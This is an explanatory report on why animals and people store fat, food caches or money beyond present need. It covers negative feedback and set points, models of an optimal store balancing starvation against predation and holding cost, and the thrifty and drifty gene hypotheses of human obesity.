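# Hoarding, caching and fat storage by animals with satiable needs

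## Needs, set points and stores

Many animals store more food or fat than they can use on the day they get it. For example, the eastern chipmunk, a small burrowing squirrel of North American woodland, goes on carrying nuts and seeds in autumn after it has eaten until it is full. According to ESF, the environmental science college of the State University of New York, chipmunks in the Adirondack mountains leave small supplies around their home range and later gather some of them into large galleries in the burrow. They use these stores in winter, and occasionally when the nut and seed crops fail for a whole year.

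Hunger explains why a chipmunk eats, but it does not explain in any simple way why the chipmunk keeps carrying food once it is no longer hungry. Animals that store fat raise a similar question, as do people who save for needs that may never come. In each case, storing continues even when the underlying need is met, at least for the day. The general question is whether a system that keeps some quantity in balance will settle at some level of stores when the future is uncertain, or keep adding to them without limit.

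### Homeostasis and satiety

*Homeostasis* means keeping an internal quantity near a level by correcting departures from it. The body regulates blood glucose this way. After dinner, glucose passes from the gut into the blood and its concentration there rises. The pancreas responds by releasing insulin, which causes the liver and muscles to take up glucose and store it as glycogen, a compound of many linked glucose units. As the concentration falls, the pancreas releases less insulin. Overnight, when no glucose arrives from the gut, the concentration starts to drop, and the liver breaks down glycogen and returns glucose to the blood. The liver holds about 100 g of glycogen, according to *Impact of postprandial glycaemia on health and prevention of disease*, which increases after meals and decreases between them.

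Engineers and physiologists call such an arrangement *negative feedback*, because the correction opposes the departure that set it off. The level that the system acts to restore is its *set point*. In the simplest version the size of the correction is proportional to the error:

correction = k × (set point − current level)

Here k is a positive number that expresses how strongly the system reacts. At the set point, the error and the correction are both zero. Real glucose control is much more complicated. *Dietary Energy Partition* (Remesar and Alemany, 2020) lists insulin, glucagon, adrenal and sex hormones and several other agents involved in it. A set point can also change. Siberian hamsters lose roughly 20 to 45% of their body and fat mass in short winter-like days. *Body mass loss during adaptation to short winter-like days increases food foraging* (Teubner and Bartness, 2009) found that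 they do not hoard more food at their winter low, although they do after losing weight in a fast. A natural reading is that the winter weight has become the new set point.

A *satiable need* is one that stops motivating behaviour once the animal has met it. For food, physiologists distinguish *satiation*, which ends a meal, from *satiety*, which delays the next one. *Changes in food preferences and ingestive behaviors after glucagon-like peptide-1 analog treatment* reports that gut hormones begin to rise within 15 minutes of the first bite and usually peak after 30 to 90 minutes, but people stop eating well before that peak.

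### Present deficits and future ones

The feedback formula contains only the present error, but a system that followed it exactly could still fill a store. The liver makes glycogen after dinner because blood glucose is too high at that moment, and the body can then use the glycogen overnight. So a store is not by itself evidence that anything in the animal acts with a view to the future.

Small birds in winter give a clearer case of acting ahead. Brodin, Nilsson and Nord (2017), in *Adaptive temperature regulation in the little bird in winter*, describe tits and chickadees of 10 to 13 g that keep a daytime body temperature of 41 to 43 °C in surroundings that may be 70 or 80 degrees colder. They cannot feed in the dark, so each day they must put on almost 10% of their lean body mass as fat, which they burn overnight. A tit that feeds in the afternoon is fattening for the night, even if it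 already has plenty of fuel for the afternoon.

Animals can store food months before they need it. In *Can optimal caching models predict changes in diurnal feeder use patterns*, Goulart, Gayen and colleagues (2026) recorded the visits of 50 tagged black-capped chickadees to eight feeders in Alberta over six weeks of late summer. The feeders always held sunflower seeds, and a chickadee takes one seed per visit. The researchers estimate that a bird needs about 45 seeds a day at that season. The birds averaged 83 visits a day, and the highest count for one bird in a day was 339. Nobody followed the birds after they left, so the caching is inferred from the surplus, but it seems the only likely explanation for a surplus of nearly 300 seeds in a day. These birds build up food for winter in late summer. The weather was mild and food was abundant, so a present shortage cannot explain the behaviour.

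An inherited response to some cue, such as shortening days, would be sufficient for all of this, so the bird doesn't need to foresee winter. But it is harder to determine how much is enough when preparing for a future deficit than when correcting a present one. The body can detect a fall in blood glucose, whereas the amount of food a chickadee will need in January is uncertain because it depends on the weather, on thieves and on what the bird can find in the meantime.

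### How long different stores last

Animals and people keep several kinds of stores. In this report, *reserves* are energy stored in the body, mainly as fat, and a *hoard* or *cache* is food stored outside it. People also store money.

Glycogen is a short-term reserve because it is heavy for the energy it holds. Remesar and Alemany estimate that it holds about half as much energy as fat by dry weight, and it also binds a lot of water. Fat tissue holds around 30 megajoules (MJ), or about 7,200 kilocalories, per kilogram. Weight matters even more to an animal that flies. According to *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* (Brodin, 2025), most birds keep even their daily reserves as fat, whereas mammals use carbohydrate for the short term.

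The table compares energy reserves with daily energy use. The human reserves are Remesar and Alemany's approximate figures for healthy adults. *The physiology of survival* (Tipton and Montgomery, 2025) gives average daily use as 2,400 kcal (10 MJ) with normal activity and 1,400 kcal (5.9 MJ) at rest. The bird is the tit modelled by Brodin and colleagues, which uses 45 kilojoules (kJ) a day at rest. The durations are reserves divided by daily use. They assume the same average use for the man and the woman, so the woman's duration is probably an underestimate.

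| Reserve | Energy | Would last, with normal activity | Would last, at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glycogen, 70 kg man | 8.2 MJ | 20 hours | 34 hours |
| Glycogen, 55 kg woman | 6.4 MJ | 15 hours | 26 hours |
| Fat, 70 kg man | 561 MJ | 56 days | 96 days |
| Fat, 55 kg woman | 445 MJ | 44 days | 76 days |
| Fat a tit gains in one winter day (0.74 g) | 27 kJ | – | 15 hours |
| Most fat the tit model allows (4 g) | 148 kJ | – | 3.3 days |

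The human figures only partly match what happens in actual starvation. Tipton and Montgomery report that death usually comes after 40 to 60 days without food, and *Adaptive Effects of Endocrine Hormones on Metabolism of Macronutrients during Fasting* estimates that the fat of an average body lasts up to about two months. On these accounts, a resting man with 96 days of fat would die before using all of it. One reason is that some tissues require glucose, which humans cannot make from fatty acids, so a starving body breaks down protein to make it. The loss of protein damages the heart and other organs and weakens resistance to infection.

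Glycogen shows the same gap between energy stored and energy available. Liver glycogen runs down after about a day of fasting in humans and after 8 to 12 hours in mice, according to *Diverging metabolic programmes and behaviours during states of starvation*. Human muscles hold four to five times as much glycogen as the liver, but *Claude Bernard’s route to the isolation of glycogen* cites an experiment in which healthy people still had half their muscle glycogen after seven days on water alone. The paper suggests that the remaining glycogen keeps the body able to make a sudden effort, as in fight or flight.

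The tit has far less margin than either human. The fat it gains in a day covers about 15 hours of rest, but the winter night in the model lasts 16 hours. The modelled birds survive the night by letting their body temperature fall, which cuts resting energy use by up to 30%. The 4 g ceiling is a technical limit of the model, well above any amount it predicts a bird will carry.

Hoards are harder to express as days of food. At the extreme of the Alberta data, a chickadee that collected 339 seeds and ate 45 would have stored 294, or about six and a half days' food at late-summer rates if it lost none. The most active hoarders in the family, such as the willow tit, may store 50,000 items or more in a year, according to Brodin, but the items vary in size and the birds do not recover them all. Money lasts as long as savings divided by spending, and the size of a body or burrow does not limit how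 much can be saved. Unlike seeds, money can meet almost any need, so meeting one need does not show that the owner has enough.

Every store has a *holding cost*, the disadvantage to the owner of keeping it. For fat, this is mainly the added weight. In the tit model, a lean bird uses energy at three times the resting rate while foraging, and a bird with the maximum load of fat uses it at five times the resting rate. Beyond a certain load, the model bird also faces a higher risk from predators. A cache in a tree adds nothing to the bird's weight, as Goulart and colleagues point out, but it can rot or be stolen. For money, the holding cost is mainly the consumption the saver gives up.

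### Seeking and storing as against eating

Keen-Rhinehart, Dailey and Bartness recount in *Physiological mechanisms for food-hoarding motivation in animals* that the animal behaviourist Wallace Craig coined the terms *appetitive* and *consummatory* in 1918 for the two parts of eating, drinking and sexual behaviour. The distinction helps in understanding the chipmunk's behaviour. Appetitive behaviour, which includes foraging and hoarding, is flexible and brings the animal into contact with what it is after. Consummatory behaviour is the more fixed and reflexive part at the end, which for food means chewing and swallowing.

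Animals' seeking and hoarding of food can vary independently of how much they eat. Keen-Rhinehart, Ondek and Schneider (2013), in *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior*, cite experiments on rats in which surgeons had cut the brainstem off from the higher brain. The rats still regulated how much they swallowed of food placed in their mouths, but they showed no appetitive behaviour. After a fast, intact hamsters hoard much more food than usual but eat only a little more. The review also applies the distinction to people, treating grocery shopping as foraging and the pantry as a hoard. Shoppers buy more food the longer they have gone without a meal, and one study it cites found that food bought to eat at home supplied 85% of the energy in people's diets.

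A chipmunk can be full and still carry nuts, because satiation ends a meal and carrying nuts is not part of the meal. Hoarding may still have a stopping point of its own. Bartness, Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues (2011) write in *Neural and hormonal control of food hoarding* that physiologists know little about the mechanisms behind hoarding, although it is common.

This literature often refers to one brain region and four molecules that affect appetite. The *hypothalamus*, a small region at the base of the brain, receives signals about the body's fuel and helps adjust appetite in response. *Ghrelin* is a hormone that signals an empty stomach and stimulates both eating and the search for food. *Leptin* is a hormone from fat tissue that signals the size of the fat reserves and tends to reduce appetite. *Neuropeptide Y* (NPY) is a brain peptide, a small protein-like molecule, that promotes food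 seeking and eating. *Agouti-related protein* (AgRP) is another such peptide and comes from nerve cells that also release NPY, as *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* describes.

The hormone leptin gives the brain a running measure of body fat. A hoard of nuts produces no such hormone, so an animal that stops hoarding when the hoard is big enough must judge its size in some other way, perhaps by sight or memory.

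### Three tests for open-ended accumulation

*Open-ended accumulation* is storing that has no level at which it stops. A store can be large, or grow when supply becomes less certain, and still have such a level. Suppose that uncertainty about future supply is u, the burden of keeping one unit of the store is c, and the store stops growing at some level S*, which may depend on both u and c. Three tests then apply to any store, whether it is fat, seeds or money.

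- **Stopping:** does storing stop at some level S* while there is still more to be had?
- **Uncertainty:** does S* stay finite as u grows?
- **Cost:** does S* fall when c rises?

The stopping test concerns the size of the store, because a chipmunk that replaces rotting nuts may carry food every day while its hoard stays the same size. The test also depends on supply, because a hoard that stops growing when the trees are bare is not evidence of what the chipmunk would do with more nuts.

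An animal that fails the stopping test is accumulating without limit. The uncertainty test detects a subtler form of open-ended accumulation, in which the animal stops storing under steady conditions but the level at which it stops rises without limit as conditions become less predictable. This test is the hardest to settle by observation, because an experimenter can raise uncertainty only so far, and a level that stays finite over the range tested might not stay finite beyond it. The cost test helps identify what kind of limit applies. If a store stops growing at the same level whatever the cost of keeping it, the animal may be following a fixed rule or have run out of room, and is probably not weighing the benefit of storing more against the cost.

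### Three views of the upper limit

Explanations of what limits a store can be grouped, for convenience, into three broad views, though researchers do not always treat them as competing.

On one view, stores have a best, finite size, at which the protection from adding a little more no longer outweighs the drawbacks of holding it. Greater uncertainty can make that size larger, and greater drawbacks make it smaller.

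Another view is that the upper limit comes from outside the animal, from predators, scarcity, spoilage or the end of the season. On this view, the animal's own controls act strongly against shortage but only weakly, or not at all, against excess.

The remaining view is that *storing is a drive of its own*, with triggers and rewards distinct from those of eating. If so, relieving hunger doesn't necessarily stop an animal from storing, though something else might.

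## The view that stores have a best, finite size

Behavioural ecologists usually explain fat storage as a compromise between the risks of starvation and predation. *Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions* (Lima, 1986) made this argument for small birds in winter. If starvation were the only danger, a bird should be as fat as possible, because a fatter bird lasts longer when snow or ice covers its food. But a fatter bird also needs more food, so it spends more time feeding in the open, and it is probably worse at escaping once a predator attacks. A bird that faces both dangers therefore does best with an intermediate amount of fat.

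Lima explored this trade-off by simulating winters with random spells in which the bird could not feed. In the simulations, the best body mass rose when these spells were more frequent or harsher and when food was more abundant, and it fell when predators were more dangerous and when the weather was warmer. The trade-off explains why wintering birds carry less fat than they could. In terms of the three tests, such a bird stops storing while more food is still available.

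### Where the best level lies

Nettle, Andrews and Bateson (2016) apply the same reasoning to people in *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans*. They defend the *insurance hypothesis*, the claim that animals and people store more fat when cues indicate that access to food is uncertain. They review models from Lima onwards, including several by John McNamara and Alasdair Houston, and report that similar results appear repeatedly under slightly different assumptions.

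Carrying fat has disadvantages for people as well as birds. Nettle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's energy expenditure changed after they gained or lost 10% of their weight. Extra weight also slows people down. In running events of 3,000 m and longer, the best performances are associated with a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of about 20, near the bottom of the normal range.

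Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016) explain in *Fatness and fitness* why the best level of fat tends to lie just above the level at which starvation is a serious risk. The time an animal can last without food grows in proportion to its reserves, but the chance of finding nothing for that long shrinks very quickly. As reserves grow, the risk of starvation therefore falls steeply and then flattens out, while the risk from predators rises slowly throughout. The best level is about where the starvation risk begins to flatten.

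In their model, an animal either forages, which exposes it to predators, or rests in a safe refuge. A predator is three times as likely to kill an animal with full reserves as one with none. With the standard settings, the animal survives best if it forages whenever its reserves are 19 units or below and rests otherwise. If moving between foraging and resting is also dangerous, there are two thresholds instead of one, and the animal lets its reserves rise and fall between them to avoid switching too often.

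A shortage of fat harms the modelled animal much more than an equal excess. The best policy therefore leaves a wide margin against starvation, and predators cause most deaths. Higginson and colleagues conclude that a low death rate from starvation does not show that starvation has been unimportant in the evolution of fat storage, since the reserves are part of the reason few animals starve.

### A model worked through

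Nettle and colleagues built a model simple enough to follow by hand. Time passes in equal periods, and in each one the animal uses 1 unit of energy, whatever its weight. It finds food with probability p, which measures how secure its food supply is. When it finds food, it can eat up to 10 units, and it stores whatever it does not use as fat.

The animal can die in two ways. Starvation is certain if its reserves are at 0, has a probability of 0.5 at 1 unit, and is practically impossible at 2 units or more. Other causes, such as predators and injuries, add a 1% risk of death per period for every unit the animal carries, so the risk is 2% at 2 units and 7% at 7 units. For an animal with reserves r above zero, the chance of surviving one period is:

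s(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(r − 1))) − 0.01r

The first term is the chance of not starving, and the second is the reduction in survival from carrying stores. Survival over a single period is highest, at 98%, with 2 units. An animal with one period to live through should therefore carry 2 units, but one with a long future must also allow for periods in which it finds nothing.

Nettle and colleagues find the best eating policy by *backward induction*, which means starting at the end and working back. They first work out the best amount to eat just before the end, for every possible level of reserves. They then move back one period and repeat the calculation, using the values they have just obtained for what follows. If F(r, t) is the best achievable chance of surviving from period t to the end with reserves r, and n is the amount eaten, then:

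F(r, t) = the maximum over n of s(r) × [p × F(r + n − 1, t + 1) + (1 − p) × F(r − 1, t + 1)]

The first part inside the square brackets covers finding food and the second covers finding none. At the end, F is 1 for any animal that still has reserves and 0 otherwise. The table shows the chance of surviving to the end, calculated from these equations, for the first three steps with p = 0.4.

| Reserves | One period left | Two periods left | Three periods left |
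|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| 2 units | **98%** | 50% | 49% |
| 3 units | 97% | **95%** | 66% |
| 4 units | 96% | 93% | **91%** |
| 5 units | 95% | 91% | 88% |

With one period left, 2 units is best. With two periods left, an animal with 2 units that finds no food will enter the last period with only 1 and will probably die, so its chance of survival is 50%. An animal with 3 units can miss a meal safely, and its chance is 95%. With three periods left, the best level is 4 units. The best level keeps rising for the first few steps because each step back adds another period in which the animal may go hungry. It then stops rising because the weight of another unit reduces survival more than the extra reserve improves it. Nettle and colleagues run the calculation over 100 periods and find that, within the first 20 steps back from the end, the best policy stops depending on the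 time left.

At p = 0.4, the animal should start eating when its reserves fall to 7 units. If it finds food when its reserves are down to 1 unit, it should eat 7, which leaves it with 7 after it has used 1. At p = 0.8, it should start eating at 4 units and never eat more than 4 in a period. At p = 1, when food is certain, it should eat only when its reserves fall to 2. An animal following this policy in effect regulates its fat around a set point, which rises as food becomes less secure.

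An animal that follows the policy for p = 0.4 but happens to find food every time fattens to 7 units and stays there, although it could eat up to 10 units in every period. The researchers also ran more realistic simulations, in which 100 animals at each value of p found food at random for 40 periods. The survivors carried more fat on average where p was lower.

With the standard holding cost of 1% per unit, the best store is 5 units larger at p = 0.4 than at p = 1, but with a holding cost of 20% per unit it is only 1 unit larger. The store in this model therefore passes the cost test.

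When food is insecure, the best target is higher for an animal that can eat at most 2 units in a period than for one that can eat 10, because the first takes longer to rebuild lost reserves. For the same reason, simulated animals limited to small meals were often well below their target. Food security explained 77% of the variation in the simulated animals' average weight when meals could be large but only 20% when they had to be small. A thin animal in a poor environment may therefore have a high target that it has no chance to reach.

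### A formula for the best store

A simpler calculation, devised for this report as an illustration, separates the effect of uncertainty from that of the holding cost. Let q = 1 − p be the chance of finding no food in a period, independently of what happened before. A store of R units lasts R periods, so it runs out if R periods in a row bring nothing, which has probability q^R. Let c be the holding cost of each unit, measured as an added risk of death. The total risk is then:

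total risk = q^R + cR

One more unit lowers the first term by about q^R × ln(1/q) and raises the second by c. The total is smallest where these are equal, which gives:

R* = ln(ln(1/q)/c) / ln(1/q)

At c = 0.01, R* is about 3.2 units for q = 0.2 and 7.7 units for q = 0.6. These values are close to the targets of 4 and 7 units that Nettle and colleagues found for the same levels of food security. The agreement is partly luck, because the formula covers only one run of missed meals and leaves out the risk of starving at 1 unit.

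For most values of q, a less secure food supply calls for a larger store, but for a given holding cost c, R* cannot exceed 1/(e × c), where e is about 2.718. At c = 0.01 the maximum is about 37 units, reached when the chance of finding nothing is about 97% in each period. Above that chance, R* falls because even a large store would probably run out, and at about 99% it is no longer worth storing anything.

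A lower holding cost also makes the best store larger. At q = 0.6, reducing c from 0.01 to 0.001 increases R* from 7.7 to 12.2 units, and every further tenfold reduction adds another 4.5. If c is zero, there is no best level, because each additional unit lowers the risk of starvation a little and an animal that minimised its risk would never have a reason to stop. In this calculation, only the holding cost keeps the best store finite, however uncertain the food supply.

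### What long shortages change

The term q^R makes long shortages extremely rare. At q = 0.6, a shortage has about a 0.6% chance of outlasting 10 periods and about a 1 in 5 million chance of outlasting 30. This may be reasonable for a bird that looks for seeds every hour and is sometimes unlucky, but it is less reasonable for a famine or a failed nut crop, where one bad day makes another more likely.

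Suppose instead that the chance of a shortage outlasting R periods is 1/R, for any R of at least 1. It is then 10% for 10 periods and still about 3% for 30. The total risk becomes 1/R + cR, which is smallest at:

R* = 1/√c

The table compares the two cases.

| Holding cost per unit, c | Best store, q = 0.2 | Best store, q = 0.6 | Best store, long shortages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 10 |
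| 0.001 | 4.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 0.0001 | 6.0 | 16.7 | 100 |
| 0 | none | none | none |

When long shortages are common, a tenfold fall in the burden of storage multiplies the best store size by about 3.2 instead of adding a fixed amount. Very large stores can therefore be best if that burden is small and long shortages sometimes occur.

Even so, the best store has a limited size whenever c is above zero. The risk of starvation cannot exceed 1, and the holding cost of a store larger than 1/c units is greater than 1. So whatever the pattern of shortages, the best store in this calculation cannot exceed 100 units at c = 0.01, or 1,000 units at c = 0.001. This argument requires every unit to add at least c to the holding cost, so it would fail if additional units added steadily less as the store grew.

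Higginson and colleagues also modelled longer shortages by adding famines whose lengths followed either an exponential or a normal distribution. With both, too little fat was still much worse than too much. Neither distribution produces very long famines as often as the 1/R case does.

### Does the animal know how secure its food is?

Nettle and colleagues assume that the animal knows p exactly. In *Towards a behavioural ecology of obesity*, a commentary on their article, Higginson, McNamara and Dall object that real animals have to learn it. They ask why people in wealthy countries with social security, who are very unlikely to starve, would store fat as though starvation were a distinct possibility. They argue that the insurance hypothesis must distinguish the actual p from the perceived p and explain why the two differ. For example, an animal in urgent need of energy might neglect to gather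 information about its surroundings.

Another is what they call an informational ratchet. An animal's fat reserves reflect the conditions it has lived through, so natural selection may have led animals to use their own fatness as evidence about those conditions. A fat animal would then behave as if its environment required a lot of fat, and would stay fat. This could make stores too large, though not necessarily unlimited, but the commentary only suggests the idea and does not test it. In the simple formula, the store cannot exceed 1/(e × c), however wrong the animal is about q, as long as it still responds to the holding cost.

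Two of the commentators had already modelled an animal that learns. In *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain during dieting* (Higginson and McNamara, 2016), food alternates between rich and poor spells, and the world is either good or bad. In the good world, rich spells last 50 periods on average and poor ones 10, while in the bad world both last 20. The animal can tell whether food is plentiful now but has to infer which world it is in, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. When food is plentiful, it should aim for larger reserves if it thinks the world is bad, because the next shortage is likely to last longer.

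Higginson and McNamara then exposed the animal in their model to alternating spells of scarcity and plenty, as in repeated dieting. It became increasingly certain that the world was bad, and between shortages it came to carry more fat than an animal with constant plenty, though its reserves still levelled off. An animal with constant plenty also fattened at first, but it eventually became convinced that the world was good, and its reserves fell back to normal. Learning therefore makes the best store size depend on past experience, but in this model it does not remove the upper limit.

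In their commentary, Higginson and colleagues also object that lowering p in the model of Nettle and colleagues both makes food less reliable and reduces the total amount available. They propose varying the largest meal as well, so that reliability can change while the average supply stays the same. For example, an animal that finds 5 units in 40% of periods and one that finds 2.5 units in 80% of periods both average 2 units per period, but the first goes without food more often.

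The abundance of food can affect how much fat an animal carries, separately from any effect of uncertainty. Lima's simulations predicted fatter birds where food was more abundant, but *Fatness and fitness* notes that other models predict the opposite, depending on the details of the food supply. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, an experiment must therefore keep the total amount of food equal, as some experiments on captive birds have done.

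### Is there always a holding cost?

The cost of storing is an assumption of these models rather than a result. Higginson and McNamara write that "some cost needs to be assumed" if fat levels are to be stable in the long term. In *Fatness and fitness*, removing the danger from predators during foraging made the best threshold very high but still finite. However, the model animal's energy use still rose with its fat, and the model also capped how much it could store. *Costs of Foraging Predispose Animals to Obesity-Related Mortality* also finds a high but fixed level of fat when food abundance is constant and foraging carries no danger.

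Field data suggest that carrying fat puts wild birds at greater risk from predators. Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins, in *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, linked changes in the body mass of British great tits since 1950 to the numbers of sparrowhawks, their main predator. According to *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management*, researchers have recorded falling midwinter fat in shorebirds and forest birds over recent decades, and connect it with the recovery of birds of prey after the ban on the pesticide DDT in the 1970s. These changes are in the direction the trade-off predicts, but the observations span many years, during which the birds' food and winter weather may also have changed.

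Direct tests of escape have given less consistent results. In some experiments heavier birds flew more slowly or took off at a shallower angle, while in others body mass made little difference. Walters (2017) points out that researchers first developed the idea that weight hinders escape with small birds in mind, for which it is plausible. Weight might hinder a ground-dwelling mammal less, and its best store would then be larger, as in the lower rows of the table.

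### Is survival the right goal?

Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, and living longer is only one way to do so. Nettle and colleagues reply that the sudden collapse at low reserves could equally represent losing the ability to reproduce, which would leave the calculation and its predictions unchanged.

The learning model of Higginson and McNamara moves further from treating survival as the goal. Its animal maximises lifetime reproduction, and time spent foraging is time it cannot spend on activities such as courting. It also uses energy twice as fast with full reserves as with none, so each additional unit of fat means more foraging later. Under normal conditions it carries an average of about 25 units out of a possible 100. The best store can therefore be finite even when survival is not the goal, although the goal affects which drawbacks of fat matter.

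None of these models describes how an animal's body or brain would carry out the best policy. In *Adaptive principles of weight regulation*, a later reply to critics, Nettle, Andrews and Bateson present the insurance hypothesis as an ultimate-level argument, meaning one about why a trait evolved rather than the mechanism that produces it. A set point that rose when food became unreliable would be enough, without a chickadee having to perform backward induction. *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* interprets the hypothesis as predicting a higher set point. The commentary by Higginson and colleagues adds that evolution may have produced simple rules instead of precise ones. Such rules could work well in most environments but lead to overeating where food is unusually rich.

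## The view that the upper limit comes from outside the animal

If animals control their eating by simple rules, their surroundings may do much to keep them lean. Food runs out, predators catch slow animals, and foraging uses energy. Without these constraints, animals should get fatter. Wild animals given extra food do tend to gain weight. *The evolution of body fatness* (Speakman, 2018) cites a review of 178 feeding studies in mammals, in which higher body weight was the most common response. The extra food also let the animals spend less time foraging, which probably reduced their exposure to predators, so these studies relax more than one constraint at once.

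Getting food also takes people less effort than it once did. In *The “Thrifty Genotype” in 1998*, Neel (1999) estimates that adults in hunter-gatherer and traditional farming societies used about 3,000 kcal a day, compared with 2,000 or less in industrial societies.

An animal's surroundings can limit its fat in two ways. A shortage of food stops it from fattening at the time. Famines and predators can also favour some inherited tendencies over others across many generations, so an animal's present controls on fat reflect past conditions. Three explanations of human obesity build on these ideas. James Neel emphasised famine in his thrifty gene hypothesis, Speakman emphasised predators in his drifty gene hypothesis, and John McNamara, Alasdair Houston and Andrew Higginson emphasised short periods of plenty in their model.

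### The thrifty gene hypothesis

Neel, a geneticist, was trying to explain diabetes rather than fat. The disease is harmful and runs strongly in families, so natural selection should have made it rare, but it is common. In *Diabetes Mellitus*, Neel (1962) suggested that the genes behind it had once been useful. He later described his proposal as a "quick insulin trigger", an unusually fast release of insulin when blood glucose rises. Hunter-gatherers who alternated between feasting and hunger would have lost less glucose through their kidneys if they had this trigger. In rich countries, where people overeat all the time, it would keep insulin high. Neel thought that the high insulin provoked other substances in the blood that oppose it, and that this caused diabetes.

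Other laboratories could confirm these opposing substances only in rare cases, so the proposal lost its physiological basis. Researchers kept the idea of a thrifty gene but revised it, arguing that any gene that promotes fat storage would help its carriers survive a famine, whether or not it had anything to do with diabetes. This version explains why people fatten easily when food is plentiful, but not why they would stop.

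Neel later moved away from single thrifty genes. He grouped type 2 diabetes, obesity and high blood pressure as "syndromes of impaired genetic homeostasis". He argued that the genes involved are mostly normal ones that long selection had fitted to work together, and that modern diet and inactivity push the systems they control past their limits. He drew part of his evidence from the Pima people of Arizona, who have very high rates of diabetes. From studies of a closely related Pima group in the mountains of Mexico, he concluded that the main cause was a change in how people lived, not their ancestry.

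He also suggested that something like a "calorie-stat" is set early in life and drives some people to eat more than they need, even after dieting successfully. This is closer to a set point that is too high than to having no upper limit.

### Would famine have made everyone fat?

Speakman's main objection is that if famines had favoured fatness throughout human evolution, everyone should now be obese. Genes come in different versions, called *alleles*, and an allele that gives a steady advantage eventually spreads to the whole population, or becomes *fixed*. Speakman assumes one famine every 150 years and an advantage of only 0.5% per famine for people with an allele that promotes obesity. A new allele would then become fixed after about 6,000 famines, or 900,000 years, so everyone would by now carry such alleles. But many people stay slim in rich countries, and *The unidentified hormonal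 defense against weight gain* points to some who are healthy at a body mass index (BMI) of 17.5 or below.

This objection works against the version in which more fat is always better, but it is weaker against Neel's original proposal. Neel thought that an insulin trigger that was too quick might be as harmful as one that was too slow, and that selection might therefore keep several alleles in the population, as it does with the sickle-cell allele, rather than fixing one.

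Speakman also argues that the pattern of famine deaths does not fit the hypothesis. Most of those who die are very young or very old, and there is no evidence that lean people die more often than obese ones, although he accepts that this might only reflect a lack of data. Hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers also do not become obese between famines, as they would have to for obesity to help them survive the next one.

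In 2008, Andrew Prentice and his colleagues defended the hypothesis by proposing that famine became an important force only after people began farming, about 12,000 years ago. Selection would then have had too little time to fix the alleles, and hunter-gatherers would have missed most of it. But this would require much stronger selection. If famines came every 150 years, there would have been 80 since farming began. With a 0.5% advantage in each famine, the odds of carrying the allele would rise only about 1.5-fold. To spread from 1 in 1,000 copies of a gene to half of them, an allele would need an advantage of about 9% in every famine. More frequent famines would reduce that figure, but selection this strong should leave traces in the genome.

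Prentice and colleagues also argue that deaths matter less than births. As Higginson and colleagues summarise the argument, food shortage harms reproduction, most of all in lean people. If that is right, it does not matter much who dies in a famine, because selection could act through adults who survive but have fewer children. This answers the point about age but not, by itself, the point about fixation, since an extra advantage for fat people would make their alleles spread faster. The defence therefore needs the late start as well as the effect on births.

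Direct evidence for the effect on births is limited. Higginson and colleagues cite a study that found only weak associations between crop yields and either survival or fertility in a pre-industrial population. They also consider the number of famine deaths a poor guide to past selection, for the reason given in the previous section.

### The drifty gene hypothesis

Speakman's alternative starts from a model of how the body controls fat. A single set point would explain why people become hungry and regain weight after a diet, but it does not easily explain why many people gain weight slowly over the years without any strong drive to eat more or any strong correction afterwards.

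The *settling point* model explains the slow gain without any active control. Suppose someone starts to eat an extra 240 kJ apple every day. The person gains fat and some lean tissue, which uses energy, so daily expenditure rises. Once it has risen by 240 kJ, the weight gain stops. In this model, fat has a limit for any fixed diet even though the body does not defend one. But the model cannot explain why people and animals overeat after starvation.

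The *dual intervention point* model combines the two. The body responds strongly if fat falls below a lower limit or rises above an upper one. Between these limits, it corrects changes weakly or not at all, and food, habits and activity determine where a person's weight settles. In an earlier form of the model, the risk of starvation set the lower limit and the risk of predation set the upper one.

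The drifty gene hypothesis concerns the upper limit. Between about 4 and 2 million years ago, human ancestors such as *Australopithecus* were small primates living among many large predators, including the sabre-toothed cat *Dinofelis*, and predators' tooth marks are common on their fossil bones. Speakman argues that those with a high upper limit were more likely to be killed by predators. *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 2 million years ago, was larger, lived in bigger groups, and used tools and fire. Many of the large predators also became extinct, perhaps because of *Homo* or perhaps, according to *Obesity*, for an unrelated reason such as climate change.

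Once predators no longer selected against fatness, mutations that raised the upper limit could persist, and they became more or less common by chance, through genetic *drift*. As a result, people today would differ widely in their upper limits. Most of those with high limits would have stayed lean while food was scarce or took hard work to obtain, and only recent abundance would have let them gain weight. *The Microbiota and Evolution of Obesity* points out that this explanation, unlike the thrifty gene hypothesis, does not require a genetic tendency to obesity ever to have been an advantage.

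Under this hypothesis, each person's fat still has an upper limit, and Speakman's genetic model predicts that a population approaches a stable distribution of body weights. He cites signs that obesity rates had begun to level off in several countries by 2018, especially among children, but changes in diet or other factors could also explain this.

### Are the two limits independent?

The drifty account requires the upper limit to rise while the lower one stays where it is. Higginson and colleagues deny that this would happen. Starvation and predation are both possible at every level of fat, so the best position for each limit should depend on both risks.

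They tested this with a version of the two-threshold model from the previous section in which the animal moves between a safer place with little food and a more dangerous place with more. It goes to the richer place when its reserves fall to 23 units and to the safer one when they reach 38. When they cut all the predation risks to a hundredth of their original values, the thresholds rose to 36 and 53 units. The animals became fatter, but the lower threshold rose almost as much as the upper one, and the distribution of fat in the population stayed roughly symmetrical.

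Higginson and colleagues also question whether an animal should ever be indifferent to its fat. Present reserves affect the chance of starving or being caught by a predator later, so there should be a best action at every level of fat. In their model, an animal between the two thresholds does best to continue whatever it is already doing, so it is not indifferent.

Speakman replied in 2018 that the data favour independent limits. During the obesity epidemic, the distribution of BMI in the United States has developed a longer tail of very heavy people. Drift in the upper limit alone would produce this pattern, but two limits moving together would not. He also rejected the idea that fat reserves switch foraging on and off. Scans of six mice every two hours showed that body fat changed little over the day and even fell during the first four hours after feeding began. Fat is therefore unlikely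 to control individual meals, but it could still influence how much an animal eats over several days, as Speakman's own lower limit requires.

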